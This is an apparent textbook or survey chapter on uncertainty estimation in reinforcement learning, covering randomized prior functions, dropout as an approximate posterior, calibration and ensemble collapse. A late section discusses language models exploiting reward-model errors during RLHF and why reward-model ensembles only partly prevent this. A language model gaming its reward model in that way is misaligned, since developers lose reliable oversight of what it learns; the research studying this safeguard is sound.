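Optimism helps in all three environments. Every episode starts afresh, and the penalty for a single step never exceeds 0.1. An agent that overestimated the value of every unvisited state would only lose time in these tests.

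Dwaracherla and colleagues studied prior functions on fixed datasets, where they could check the predictions directly. They distinguish predicting one outcome from predicting several jointly. Suppose one forecaster knows that a coin is fair, and another knows only that it has either two heads or two tails. Both give heads a probability of one half on the next flip, but for ten heads in a row, the first gives 1 in 1,024 and the second still gives one half. Only the joint prediction shows that the second forecaster could still learn which coin it is.

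On an image-classification dataset, ensembles of 100 networks with and without prior functions performed similarly on single predictions, but the ensemble with prior functions was much better on joint predictions. A standard test of accuracy on single inputs could therefore miss most of what a prior contributes. The advantage on joint predictions nearly vanished when Dwaracherla and colleagues gave wrong labels to a quarter of the images in half the classes. They suspected that their random networks made ineffective priors in that setting.

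### Choosing the prior scale

The prior scale largely determines whether an agent explores. Suppose an agent has learned that one door gives a reward of 0.5 and has never opened the other, whose value has a Gaussian prior with mean 0. The table shows how often an ensemble member gives the unopened door a higher value than the familiar one, and how often none of the members in an ensemble of 20 does.

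| Prior standard deviation | A given member prefers the unopened door | No member of 20 prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00003% | over 99.99% |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 63% |
| 1 | 31% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 48% | 0.0002% |

The second row shows a difference between an ensemble and exact posterior sampling. An exact sampler draws a new hypothesis in every episode, so it would open the door after 44 episodes on average. The ensemble draws its prior functions once and keeps them. If all 20 members start with a low value for the unopened door, the agent never opens it, unless it does so through a random action or training on other states raises that value.

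Osband and colleagues tried several prior scales on the grid and used 10. On the cart and pole, small scales made the agent settle for keeping still, while large scales slowed learning because training took longer to remove the effect of the prior.

This slowdown does not occur in Lemma 3, where a larger prior variance also reduces the penalty on corrections, so one visit cancels almost all of the prior draw, however large it is. In a deep network, f_k has to learn an equally large output of the opposite sign to cancel the draw, which takes many small training steps. The scale therefore affects how fast the agent learns as well as its initial uncertainty.

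Theory gives only a rough lower limit on the prior's scale. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the randomized value functions behind these agents, in which the random perturbation of the values shrinks as visits accumulate but should be large enough to outweigh the error from approximate Bellman updates. Nobody knows that error in advance for a neural network, so researchers try several scales and keep the best, as Dwaracherla and colleagues did separately for each image problem. An engineer cannot tune a prior this way in the real environment if one bad setting could lead to a catastrophe.

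### Prior functions and the Bellman update

A prior function also complicates learning, because it appears on both sides of the Bellman equation. Diaz-Bone and colleagues rearrange the training error and show that the trained network is in effect learning from an altered reward:

r + γ · g(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

Here g is the scaled prior function. With one-hot states, a prior standard deviation of 10 and γ = 0.9, the added terms have a standard deviation of about 13.5. If the real rewards are at most 1, most of what the network has to fit is random. A perfect learner would cancel the added terms exactly, but a real network leaves errors, which spread because it trains on its own estimates.

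Diaz-Bone and colleagues use three networks. One learns values from the rewards alone, another learns to cancel the prior in visited states, and the third carries whatever remains uncancelled back to earlier states. When they estimated the value of a fixed policy on the cart-pole task, this split made the uncertainty follow the actual errors more closely and separated familiar states from unfamiliar ones better. They also replaced the usual random network with random waves of a chosen length, because the usual network lets uncertainty shrink between separate clusters of data.

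Their complete agent, DEVOTE, departs further from posterior sampling. It passes back the absolute value of the uncancelled prior and adds it to the estimated reward as a bonus, so a prior draw of −12 in an unvisited state attracts the agent as strongly as a draw of +12. In the maze and running-robot experiments, DEVOTE explored more widely than the other agents because it treated all uncertainty as a reason to go somewhere, including uncertainty from a very low predicted value.

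### A prior made of invented transitions

Vashishtha applies the idea of invented observations to deep agents. The method uses a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over probability distributions. Its base distribution describes the data the agent expects beforehand, and its concentration α sets how many observations that expectation counts for. After n real observations, the posterior mean mixes the real data and the base distribution in the proportion n to α. As α shrinks to zero, the method reduces to the Bayesian bootstrap.

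The resulting agent, DP-DQN, has one network and no ensemble. An episode goes as follows:

1. The agent invents 50 transitions. It picks the state, action and next state at random, and a reward between 0 and the highest possible reward, so no invented transition is ever a loss.
2. It gives the invented transitions random weights by "stick-breaking": the first takes a random fraction of a stick, the second takes a random fraction of what remains, and so on.
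3. It trains the network for half as many steps as the episode is long, mixing the invented transitions with random samples from the replay buffer.
4. It freezes the network and follows its highest-valued actions until the episode ends.

In the next episode, the agent invents new transitions and so acts on a somewhat different hypothesis. It doesn't reset the network, so each hypothesis also depends on earlier ones.

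Following the formula exactly causes a problem that Vashishtha calls prior swamping. With α = 3 and 100,000 stored transitions, the invented transitions would have less than 0.01% of the weight. Early in a task with rare rewards, nearly all of the stored transitions are repeated failures. In a table with a separate entry for each state and action, the low weight would do no harm, since failures elsewhere don't affect an unvisited entry. But in a shared network trained for only a few steps per episode, the invented transitions would have almost no effect.

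Vashishtha's remedy is to measure experience by prediction error instead of by the number of transitions. At each training step, the agent compares its prediction errors with their running standard deviation. An error at least that large counts as 1, a smaller error counts as a proportional fraction, and the agent adds the batch average to a counter, C. The expected weight of the invented data is 4/(4 + C), so it starts at 100% and falls to 10% when C reaches 36. Repeated failures that the network already predicts well are meant to add almost nothing to C.

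The counter has two weaknesses. First, it measures errors relative to their recent size, so it can rise even when all errors are small. If the errors were normally distributed with exactly the running standard deviation, each training step would add about 0.63 regardless of their absolute size. Second, it is a single number for the whole environment, so a surprise in one place reduces the weight of the prior everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited.

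Vashishtha tested the agent on the diver's grid, usually called DeepSea. With N = 20, DP-DQN succeeded in all ten runs, first reaching the treasure after about 400 episodes and learning the best policy after about 600. An ensemble of 20 members with randomized prior functions needed about 5,200 episodes. Total computing time was 5 seconds for DP-DQN and 103 seconds for the ensemble. Without invented transitions, DP-DQN never found the treasure in 10,000 episodes, as expected of an agent that only reweights its own data. With a larger network, the full agent solved the N = 50 grid in about 1,900 episodes, and its learning time grew roughly as N^1.45.

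Vashishtha says the counter is why the agent settles on the best policy soon after finding the treasure. The discovery is a large surprise, so the invented data quickly lose weight. This speeds up learning in a world with one treasure and no traps, but if there were undiscovered dangers, it would also remove the agent's uncertainty about places it had not yet checked.

Some of the other results depend on what the prior contained. In a corridor where the best policy is always to move forward, the agent found the reward in its first episode, but the invented transitions already gave a reward of about 1 for moving forward and about 0 for moving back. RiverSwim is a fairer test because DP-DQN's invented rewards averaged zero. It is a chain of six states with a small reward downstream, a large one upstream, and a current that sometimes pushes the agent back downstream. DP-DQN solved it in 27 episodes,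 a plain DQN in 44, and PSRL in 7.

On the larger DeepSea grid (N = 20), the agent never found the treasure when the invented rewards averaged zero. Randomized prior functions also average zero, but they give every action in every state its own random value, so taking the maximum always produces optimism. DP-DQN has only 50 invented transitions for 800 state-action pairs, probably too few for the maximum to have the same effect. Vashishtha then set each invented reward to the largest of ten Gaussian draws, which raised the average to 1.54 standard deviations. With these rewards, the agent solved every run in about 610 episodes.

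An average of −1 had the opposite effect. In RiverSwim, the agent stayed with the small downstream reward of 0.05 in 80% of runs, because it expected anything untried to be worse.

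## Dropout as a substitute for a posterior

Training 20 separate networks takes about 20 times as much computation as training one, but dropout produces many different Q-functions from a single network. It began as a way to stop networks from memorizing their training data. At every training step, each unit has a fixed chance, called the dropout rate, of switching off and outputting zero. The random pattern of on and off units is the dropout mask, which differs from a bootstrap mask, which selects data. After training, engineers normally leave all the units on and scale the weights down to compensate.

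Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed keeping dropout on when the network makes predictions, a procedure called Monte Carlo dropout. Each run on the same input then gives a somewhat different output. Gal and Ghahramani argued that these outputs approximate draws from a Bayesian posterior, so their spread measures epistemic uncertainty. They used 1,000 runs per input for their plots, but ten gave a reasonable estimate.

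### The variational argument

Variational inference replaces a posterior that nobody can compute with the closest distribution from a simpler family. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a candidate distribution q over the weights, the best choice is the one that minimizes this sum:

average misfit to the data, with weights drawn from q + KL divergence of q from the prior

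Neither term contains p(D), the part of Bayes' rule that makes the exact posterior intractable. Gal and Ghahramani then connect this sum to dropout in three steps:

1. They choose a family in which q takes fixed weight matrices and sets random columns to zero. A column holds the outgoing weights of one unit, so this is the same as switching units off.
2. They estimate the average misfit by drawing one set of weights for each data point. A dropout training step already does this.
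3. They approximate the KL term by a penalty on the squared weights. This is weight decay, which many engineers use anyway.

Ordinary training with dropout and weight decay therefore minimizes an approximation of the variational sum, and the uncertainty estimate requires no extra training. The posterior is that of a deep Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions built up in layers.

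Monte Carlo dropout gave held-out data a higher probability than two specialized Bayesian methods did on all ten standard regression datasets tested. That probability also depends on an assumed noise level, which Gal and Ghahramani tuned for each dataset, so it only partly tests the spread of predictions that dropout produces.

### Acting on a sample

Each sample from the dropout distribution is a mask that determines which units are dropped. A network with 1,000 droppable units contains 2^1000 thinned networks, which share the same weights but each define a Q-function. To imitate posterior sampling, the agent draws a mask, runs the state through the thinned network and takes the action with the highest value. It can keep the mask for the whole episode or draw a new one at every step.

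Gal and Ghahramani redrew the dropout mask at every step. Their agent moved around a flat world with nine "eyes", collecting red circles for reward and avoiding green ones that carried a penalty. With a dropout rate of 0.1, it passed an average reward of 1 within 25 training batches, while an agent that explored by taking occasional random actions needed 175. After about 1,000 batches, the dropout agent seemed to stop improving. Gal and Ghahramani attribute this to it still sampling random moves, while the other agent had stopped exploring. A posterior sampler should also stop exploring by itself once it has enough data.

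### Why more data does not narrow the spread

In 2018, Osband and colleagues turned this weakness into a formal objection, the first lemma of their paper on randomized priors. It can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. A posterior narrows as evidence accumulates.
2. Training with dropout minimizes the average loss over the dataset, plus a penalty on the weights. Copying every data point a thousand times leaves the average unchanged, so the best weights are also unchanged.
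3. The spread of the outputs depends only on the weights and the dropout rate, and the engineer fixes the rate in advance.
4. The dropout distribution is therefore the same after one copy of the data as after a thousand, and it cannot be a good approximation to the posterior in both cases.

The lemma holds for any network architecture and any loss function. Osband and colleagues call it "somewhat contrived", since real data rarely consist of exact copies. It also assumes a fixed penalty, whereas the penalty in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of data points N grows. At least in the simple network described next, extra copies would then weaken the penalty and allow slightly larger weights, which would widen the spread slightly when more data should narrow it.

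### A network simple enough to solve

Osband and colleagues work through a linear network that estimates a single number, such as the average reward of a lever. It has d units, each with one weight, and each unit stays on with probability p. The prediction is the sum of the weights whose units are on. The best solution gives every unit the same weight, and the standard deviation of the predictions is then

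spread = mean × √((1 − p) / (d·p))

This formula does not depend on the number of observations, so with 100 units and p = 0.5, the spread is always a tenth of the mean. The table compares this spread with the exact posterior for a lever whose rewards have a noise variance of 1, given a prior standard deviation of 10. The dropout network has no weight decay.

| Pulls | Exact posterior spread | Dropout spread, average reward 10 | Dropout spread, average reward 0 |
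|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |

Dropout's uncertainty about the first lever happens to be correct after one pull, but is about 100 times too large after 10,000. For a lever whose rewards have averaged zero, dropout gives no uncertainty from the start. Adding 10 to every reward would therefore increase the agent's uncertainty without justification.

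The fourth lemma in the same paper shows how this affects an agent choosing between two levers. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, the other with probability 1/2 + ε, and each has its own units. At every step, the mask has a (1 − p)^d chance of switching off all the units for the better lever. Its sampled value is then zero, and the agent picks the worse lever at least half the time. Because the chance of such a mask never shrinks, the regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas under exact posterior sampling it grows only logarithmically.

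Osband and colleagues call their bound very conservative. With 100 units and p = 0.5, the chance that all of them switch off is negligible. Ordinary variation between masks does far more harm. If two levers give a reward 50% and 60% of the time, an agent that has already learned both averages still picks the worse one in about 10% of steps, however long it plays.

The lemma depends on each lever having its own units. In many Q-networks, all the action values come from the same hidden units, so one mask affects them all. In the linear model, a shared mask multiplies both estimates by the same factor, so it never changes their order. The agent then doesn't explore, and if the wrong lever looks better after the first few pulls, it may stay with that lever forever.

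### A positive estimate can never turn into a loss

Another consequence of the linear model, more important for danger, is that no sample is negative if the mean is positive. The weights are all equal, so they have the same sign, and a mask can only remove some of them. Every sample therefore lies between 0 (all units off) and the mean divided by p (all units on).

Suppose the risky door from the earlier examples has given a reward of 1 on 200 occasions and −100 once. Its average reward is about 0.5, so with p = 0.5 every dropout sample lies between 0 and about 1. The dropout agent therefore assigns zero probability to the door's true average being negative, even though it trained on the loss, while the Bayesian agent from those examples assigns about 40% after the same 201 openings.

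### What carries over to deep networks

The limits on the samples hold only for the linear model. A deep network has weights of both signs, so a mask can remove the positive contributions to a value and leave the negative ones, which can produce a negative sample for a state with a positive estimate. But the size and frequency of such samples depend on how training happened to distribute the estimate across the units, and need not reflect any evidence of danger.

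Most networks also add a trainable offset to each output, and dropout normally doesn't drop these offsets. In the linear example, an offset without weight decay would learn the average by itself, and the other weights would shrink to zero. The spread would then be zero after a single pull, whereas without the offset it never shrinks.

The first lemma does carry over, because it makes no assumption about the architecture. Osband and colleagues illustrated it with a small network of two hidden layers, whose dropout spread did not narrow as they added data, while a bootstrapped ensemble behaved much more reasonably. In their 2016 paper on bootstrapped DQN, they had also been unable to get useful uncertainty from dropout on a regression problem with noisy data. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found that the spread in small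 nonlinear networks was nearly the same whether or not there was data nearby.

### Learning the dropout rate

The third premise of the objection is that the engineer fixes the dropout rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept this criticism in *Concrete Dropout*. They point out that a network with a fixed rate can reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, but the same weights also have to fit the data. They call this a "degeneracy" and propose learning a separate rate for each layer along with the weights.

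Dropout leaves each unit either on or off, so the loss can't be differentiated with respect to the dropout rate. Concrete dropout replaces the on/off value with a random number between 0 and 1 that is nearly always close to 0 or 1. It also adds a term to the training objective that pushes the rate towards 0.5, where dropout is most random. This term shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, so with enough data the fit dominates and the rate can fall.

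Gal and colleagues tested this on points scattered around a straight line, using three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The learned dropout rates were near 0.5 with 10 points, and both the rates and the epistemic uncertainty fell as the data grew. With 10,000 points, the rates were still between 0.2 and 0.4, which is high for a problem with only a slope and an intercept to learn. In a reinforcement learning test, the uncertainty of an agent's learned model of a cart and pendulum fell from episode to episode. The agent matched the reward of an earlier agent with a hand-picked rate of 0.1.

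Learning the rate removes the basis for the first and fourth lemmas. Osband and colleagues reply that it gives no guarantee about how quickly the uncertainty shrinks or how far it is from the exact posterior. In the linear model, the samples all have the same sign whatever the rate. Each layer also has one rate for all inputs, so plentiful data about safe states can lower the rate for a state the agent has never visited.

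*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Q-Learning* (2020) uses concrete dropout in a deep Q-network so that the network learns its dropout rate during training. Engineers usually choose this rate by testing it on held-out data, but an agent's data keep changing as its policy improves.

### Estimating the noise separately

In the linear network, any two datasets with the same average give the same dropout distribution. The distribution is therefore the same for a lever that always gives a reward of 0.5 and one that gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Heteroscedastic variants, which allow the noise to vary, add a second output that estimates how noisy the outcomes are for each input. In the straight-line test, Gal and colleagues' noise estimate approached the true value as the data grew. *Which Model to Trust* (2021) splits the output in the same way for agents that control simulated machines.

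The second output measures only aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic part, which posterior sampling needs, still comes from the masks.

### Does dropout approximate a different posterior?

A defender of dropout can say that it was never meant to match the posterior that Osband and colleagues have in mind, since every posterior depends on a model and a prior. One difficulty for this defence is in the variational argument for dropout, which Ghahramani co-wrote. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) show that the argument's KL divergence is undefined, because dropout puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings and a Gaussian prior gives any such set zero probability.

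Gal and Ghahramani proposed blurring each point with a little noise, and Gal later proposed replacing the prior with a fine grid. Hron and colleagues prove that both repairs lead to the same training objective in the limit, after subtracting a quantity that grows to infinity, so the training procedure is unchanged. They leave open whether minimizing the repaired objective gives a sensible approximation to the posterior.

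Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, illustrate the problem with a ten-weight model. Dropout allows only 1,024 settings of the weights, and none matched the true function, so dropout gave that function zero probability. They suggest reading dropout as a different model, in which each weight has its own on/off switch and the prior sets how often the switches are on. This is a legitimate model, but under this reading dropout learns a single best value for each weight and keeps drawing the switches from the prior. All of the spread comes from the switches, which are never updated on the data, so this defence explains why the first lemma holds but doesn't resolve the problem it identifies.

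### Dropout agents in practice

*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared more than 50 configurations on contextual bandits, problems in which the agent sees a situation, chooses once and receives a reward. Dropout helped on some of these problems. The best of its three versions had an average rank of 20.3, where lower is better, against 28.7 for the best network that never explored. Exact Bayesian regression on a network's last layer averaged 17.4.

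Riquelme and colleagues also designed a harder problem called the wheel. One action gives a reward of about 1.2 everywhere, but near the rim, one of four other actions gives about 50. The thinner the rim, the fewer chances an agent has to discover the large reward. They report that dropout could not solve challenging synthetic exploration tasks like this one.

In *Deep Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2018), learning the dropout rate with concrete dropout reduced regret further. On a casino task, total regret was 1,258, compared with 1,536 for a fixed rate and 2,718 for occasional random actions.

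None of these bandits requires a plan over many steps, but the diver's grid does. Osband and colleagues tuned the dropout rate and how often the agent redrew its mask on that grid, and allowed up to 50,000 episodes, but dropout still failed when the grid was large. The best setting kept each unit on with probability 0.1 and redrew the mask at every step, so the agent lacked the consistency across steps that deep exploration needs.

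One possible reason comes from the linear model. Until the diver finds the treasure, moving left has earned 0 and moving right has earned slightly less. If each cell and action has its own linear estimate, every sample for moving right is zero or below, so the diver never has a reason to go right. A randomized prior function adds the missing optimism, but dropout has no equivalent. Osband and colleagues also argue that dropout does not pass uncertainty back through the Bellman targets.

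Recent work in reinforcement learning tends to use dropout to gauge uncertainty. *When to ASK* (2026) uses the variance across dropout masks to decide when an agent should ask a language model for help. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) runs each network five times during training and turns the spread of the outputs into rewards for simulated drivers. Its stated reason for choosing dropout is simplicity, and it does not test the estimates against alternatives. After training, the drivers don't compute their uncertainty.

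Dropout has to meet a lower standard as an uncertainty gauge than as a posterior sampler, because a gauge can work as long as the spread of predictions is larger in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. But the gauge still depends on the dropout rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), which applies concrete dropout to car-crash models, notes that when the rate is set by hand, the variance collapses if the rate is too low and the predictions get worse if it is too high.

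## Calibration and collapse where data are thin

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if it agrees with the errors that occur. A method that predicts a probability distribution for each state's value is calibrated if, for every percentage p, the true value falls below the distribution's p-th percentile in p percent of cases. If the distributions are Gaussian, about 68% of the true values should then lie within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. In Singh's tests of a robot model, far fewer did.

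The usual measure of calibration for yes-or-no outcomes is expected calibration error. Predictions are grouped by stated probability, and the error is the average gap between each group's mean stated probability and the observed frequency of the outcome, weighted by group size. If a model assigns 90% probability to each of 100 answers and 80 are right, the gap for that group is 0.10.

This average can hide a complete failure in a small region. If one test case in a thousand comes from an unfamiliar state, and the model is completely confident and wrong in all of them, the calibration error rises by at most 0.001. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language-model training, accepted errors of up to 0.05 when choosing settings. Test data often contain no such cases. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) notes that a standard regression benchmark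 draws its test points at random from the full dataset, so they come from the same regions as the training points. One popular method did well on that benchmark but could fail badly when the test points lay between clusters of training data.

### Four separate properties

Calibration concerns the scale of the uncertainty, and only on average. An agent that samples from its beliefs depends on four properties:

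- Scale: the spread of the predictions is as large as the typical error.
- Ranking: the spread is larger in states where the errors are larger. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.
- Joint predictions: the method is right about which errors occur together.
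- Concentration: the spread shrinks at the right rate as data accumulate.

A method can have one of these without the others. The table compares the exact posterior with two faulty methods on the earlier lever example, with a noise variance of 1 and a prior standard deviation of 10.

| Standard deviation after | 100 visits | 1 visit | No visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10 |
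| Method that divides everything by 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Method that is equally unsure everywhere | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Dividing the spreads by 100 keeps their ranking perfect but makes them far too small. As in the earlier table of prior scales, an agent with such small spreads would almost never leave a familiar door worth 0.5 for an unopened one. The constant method has the right scale on average over the three cases but cannot distinguish a familiar state from an unknown one. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) includes a similar forecaster that gave the same prediction for every input. Its calibration error on a dataset of online workers was 0.000, compared with about 0.08 for the trained networks.

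Joint predictions are easier to overlook than predictions about single states. Suppose an agent must cross ten icy patches and gives each a 10% chance of being deadly. If the dangers are independent, it survives all ten with probability 0.35, and one safe crossing gives no information about the other patches. If a single cause, such as the overnight temperature, makes either all of them deadly or none, it survives with probability 0.9, and one safe crossing shows that the other nine are safe. A test that checks one patch at a time cannot distinguish these two beliefs.

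Dropout with a fixed rate lacked concentration in the earlier lever example, where its spread stayed the same however much data it had.

### A hole in the data

Vashishtha tested several methods on data with a hole in the middle. Each input is a point in a square, and the training points all lie in a ring between 1.3 and 2.45 units from the centre. The value to predict rises and falls with distance from the centre, plus random noise with standard deviation 0.3. A good method should be much less certain in the hole than on the ring.

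The test measured uncertainty as the information, in nats, that a forecaster would gain about the outcome by learning which of ten sampled models was correct. "Variational weights" refers to a network that gives each weight its own independent Gaussian distribution. The last column converts the uncertainty in the hole into a standard deviation across the models, assuming Gaussian predictions with the true noise level.

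| Method | Hole (nats) | Ring (nats) | Ratio, rounded | Approximate spread in the hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process prior | 1.41 | 0.18 | 8 | 1.2 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.54 | 0.14 | 4 | 0.42 |
| Dropout | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 | 5 | 0.27 |
| Variational weights | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.12 |

The plain ensemble has a higher ratio than the ensemble with prior functions, but only about half as much uncertainty in the hole. It ranks uncertainty well, but the scale is probably too small. The true value is 1 at the centre of the hole and −1 two thirds of the way to its edge, so a spread of 0.27 would be enough only if the ensemble's average happened to follow that curve without any data. Variational weights give slightly less uncertainty in the hole than on the ring, when they should give more.

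Vashishtha both ran the test and invented the method that came first in it. The method's prior also had useful information, because for each model it scattered 50 invented points evenly over the square used in the test. The hole covers about an eighth of the square, so on average about six invented points landed inside it. A Bayesian may reasonably know the range of the inputs in advance, which is easy with two coordinates. Knowing the range is much harder for an agent that sees camera images, because nobody can list the images it might receive. Higher uncertainty in the hole is also not automatically better, because the right amount depends on the prior.

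### Why uncertainty disappears between clusters

The poor result for variational weights fits an earlier theorem. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. They proved that for variational weights, the variance at the centre of the input space cannot exceed the sum of the variances at two points on opposite sides of it, so if the variance is low at both points, it must also be fairly low at the centre.

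For dropout the restriction is stronger. If dropout applies only to the hidden units, the output variance is a sum over those units, where each term is a constant times the square of the unit's activation. A ReLU activation is a straight line cut off at zero, so its square is convex, and so is the sum. The variance between two points therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those points, whatever the prior, learning rate or training time.

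Exact inference does not have this problem. Foong and colleagues compared both methods with long Markov chain Monte Carlo runs and with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that matches an infinitely wide network and whose posterior can be computed exactly. In both references, uncertainty was clearly higher between two clusters of data than near them.

Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, both approximations can in principle represent any continuous pattern of means and variances. In practice, the trained networks were often about ten times too confident between clusters of data and somewhat too uncertain at the clusters, and adding layers did not help. When the researchers started training from a solution with the right uncertainty in the gap, training removed that uncertainty. They concluded that the training objective causes at least part of the problem.

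Each method then started with five labelled examples of ship-engine measurements and selected 50 more to be labelled, one at a time, always choosing the example with the most uncertain prediction. The Gaussian process reached an error of 0.04, against 0.12 with random examples. Dropout with one hidden layer did worse than random selection, with an error of 0.69 against 0.22, because it kept selecting from clusters it had already sampled heavily, where its uncertainty did not shrink. Dropout with three hidden layers did about 10% better than random selection.

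Newer results suggest that randomized priors can fail in gaps too. Diaz-Bone and colleagues fitted a ten-member ensemble, with and without ordinary random-network priors, to clusters of points on a line, and in both cases the uncertainty collapsed between the clusters. This may be because their random-network prior was close to a straight line over the range they tested, and a trained network that cancels a straight line at both ends of a gap will usually cancel it in the middle as well. The random waves they used instead change too quickly for that, so the uncertainty grew with distance from the data. However, the wavelength has to be chosen, and the method assumes that distance between inputs is a good measure of similarity, which is plausible for a robot's joint angles but much less so for images.

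### Predictions about several inputs at once

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark for measuring joint predictions. It generates small classification problems by drawing a random neural network and using it to label random points. Each method trains on between 1 and 1,000 labelled points. The benchmark scores the method's probabilities for single labels and for ten labels jointly by their distance from the true probabilities. Lower scores are better in every column of the table.

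| Method | Calibration error | Loss, one label | Loss, ten labels jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational weights | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The plain ensemble and dropout are no better than one ordinary network at predicting single labels, and barely better at joint predictions. The ensemble with prior functions has the second-best joint score, but someone choosing a method by calibration error would reject it because its error is the highest in the table.

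The joint score mattered for decisions. Osband and colleagues ran the same methods on a bandit problem with 1,000 actions, using posterior sampling to choose actions for 50,000 steps. Regret was strongly correlated with the joint score but not significantly with the single-label score. They left out Markov chain Monte Carlo because it needed orders of magnitude more computation. A follow-up, *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), again found that tuned methods tie on single predictions but differ on joint ones, and that methods with better joint predictions do better in decision problems. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports that adding a small network called an epinet to a larger network can match the usual single-label scores and give better joint predictions than the rival methods with less computation.

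The benchmark favours prior functions in one respect, because its true answers come from random networks and a prior function is also a random network, so the prior is close to the right one. Osband and colleagues found similar rankings when they varied the width and type of the networks, but the networks were still random. The test points also come from the same distribution as the training points, so the benchmark measures what happens with few data, not what happens in a region with none.

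### How members come to agree

The simplest cause of collapse is that the ensemble members learn the same function. Vieira and colleagues trained ensembles of graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected items, such as sensors on a road network, by passing information between neighbours. On a traffic-speed dataset, the five-member ensemble was more accurate than a constant forecast. But it did worse on a score that penalizes a model for giving low probability to what actually happened, with 2.39 against 1.37 for the constant forecast (lower is better). Its uncertainty was low nearly everywhere and sometimes peaked at sensors whose readings it had trained on. A Gaussian process built on the road map scored 0.98.

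The traffic data were the worst of the eight cases. In the others, the ensembles usually beat the constant forecast, but by little more than a single network did. Ensembles of image classifiers typically give the correct answers about 20% more probability than one classifier does. For graph classification the gain was below 1%, and for predicting numbers it was usually about 5%. Most of the gain came from averaging the predictions, and ensembles of ten did no better than ensembles of five. The members computed nearly the same function with different weights, and averaging those weights into one network generally gave a worse network.

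Vieira and colleagues explain this with a bound. If every member fits the training nodes exactly, then

V ≤ (ρ − E) / λ

Here V is the members' total variance over all nodes, ρ is the average change in the networks' predictions between neighbours, and E is the least change needed to fit the training labels. The number λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes. The members agree at the training nodes, so if predictions change slowly from one neighbour to the next, the members cannot differ much at the nodes in between. On the same simple example, networks that ignored the graph disagreed freely between training points, so the effect depends on smoothing. Smoothing does not fully explain the effect, since a Bayesian network of the same type scored 1.32 on the traffic data.

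#### Members built on the same pretrained model

Reward models are networks trained on human comparisons to score a language model's answers, and developers use the scores as rewards when training the language model. During this training the language model drifts towards answers unlike those that people compared, so the reward model has to score answers for which it has little data. A common safeguard is to train several reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways of combining their scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. The last two protect against an error only if at least one of the models doesn't share it.

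Ensemble members often make the same errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward-model errors but did not eliminate it, because all members showed similar error patterns. Members with different pretraining seeds generalized better than members that differed only in fine-tuning. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that disagreement within such an ensemble was only weakly related to its errors, and that choosing new training examples by disagreement was no better than choosing at random. They attributed this partly to the members sharing one underlying model. The shared trunk in a bootstrapped Q-network causes the same problem on a much smaller scale.

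*RewardUQ* compared four designs: several small heads on one frozen model, several lightweight adapters that alter the model itself, dropout, and a Bayesian version of the last layer. No design was best in every case, and the starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Heads and Bayesian last layers did well on a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs but fell behind on a generic one. The comparison measured only the quality of the uncertainty estimates and did not use them to train a language model.

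Some disagreement between reward models is meaningless because human comparisons only record which answer is better. If one head scores every answer 5 points higher than another, the two agree on every comparison and fit the data equally well. RewardUQ adds a penalty that keeps scores centred around zero, and another that keeps each head near its random starting weights to preserve diversity. Osband and colleagues tried the second kind of penalty in their 2018 agents and found little benefit.

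#### Larger networks

Disagreement also tends to shrink as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ten-member ensembles of progressively wider networks on pictures of handwritten digits. Accuracy stayed about the same, but disagreement fell, even on pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data.

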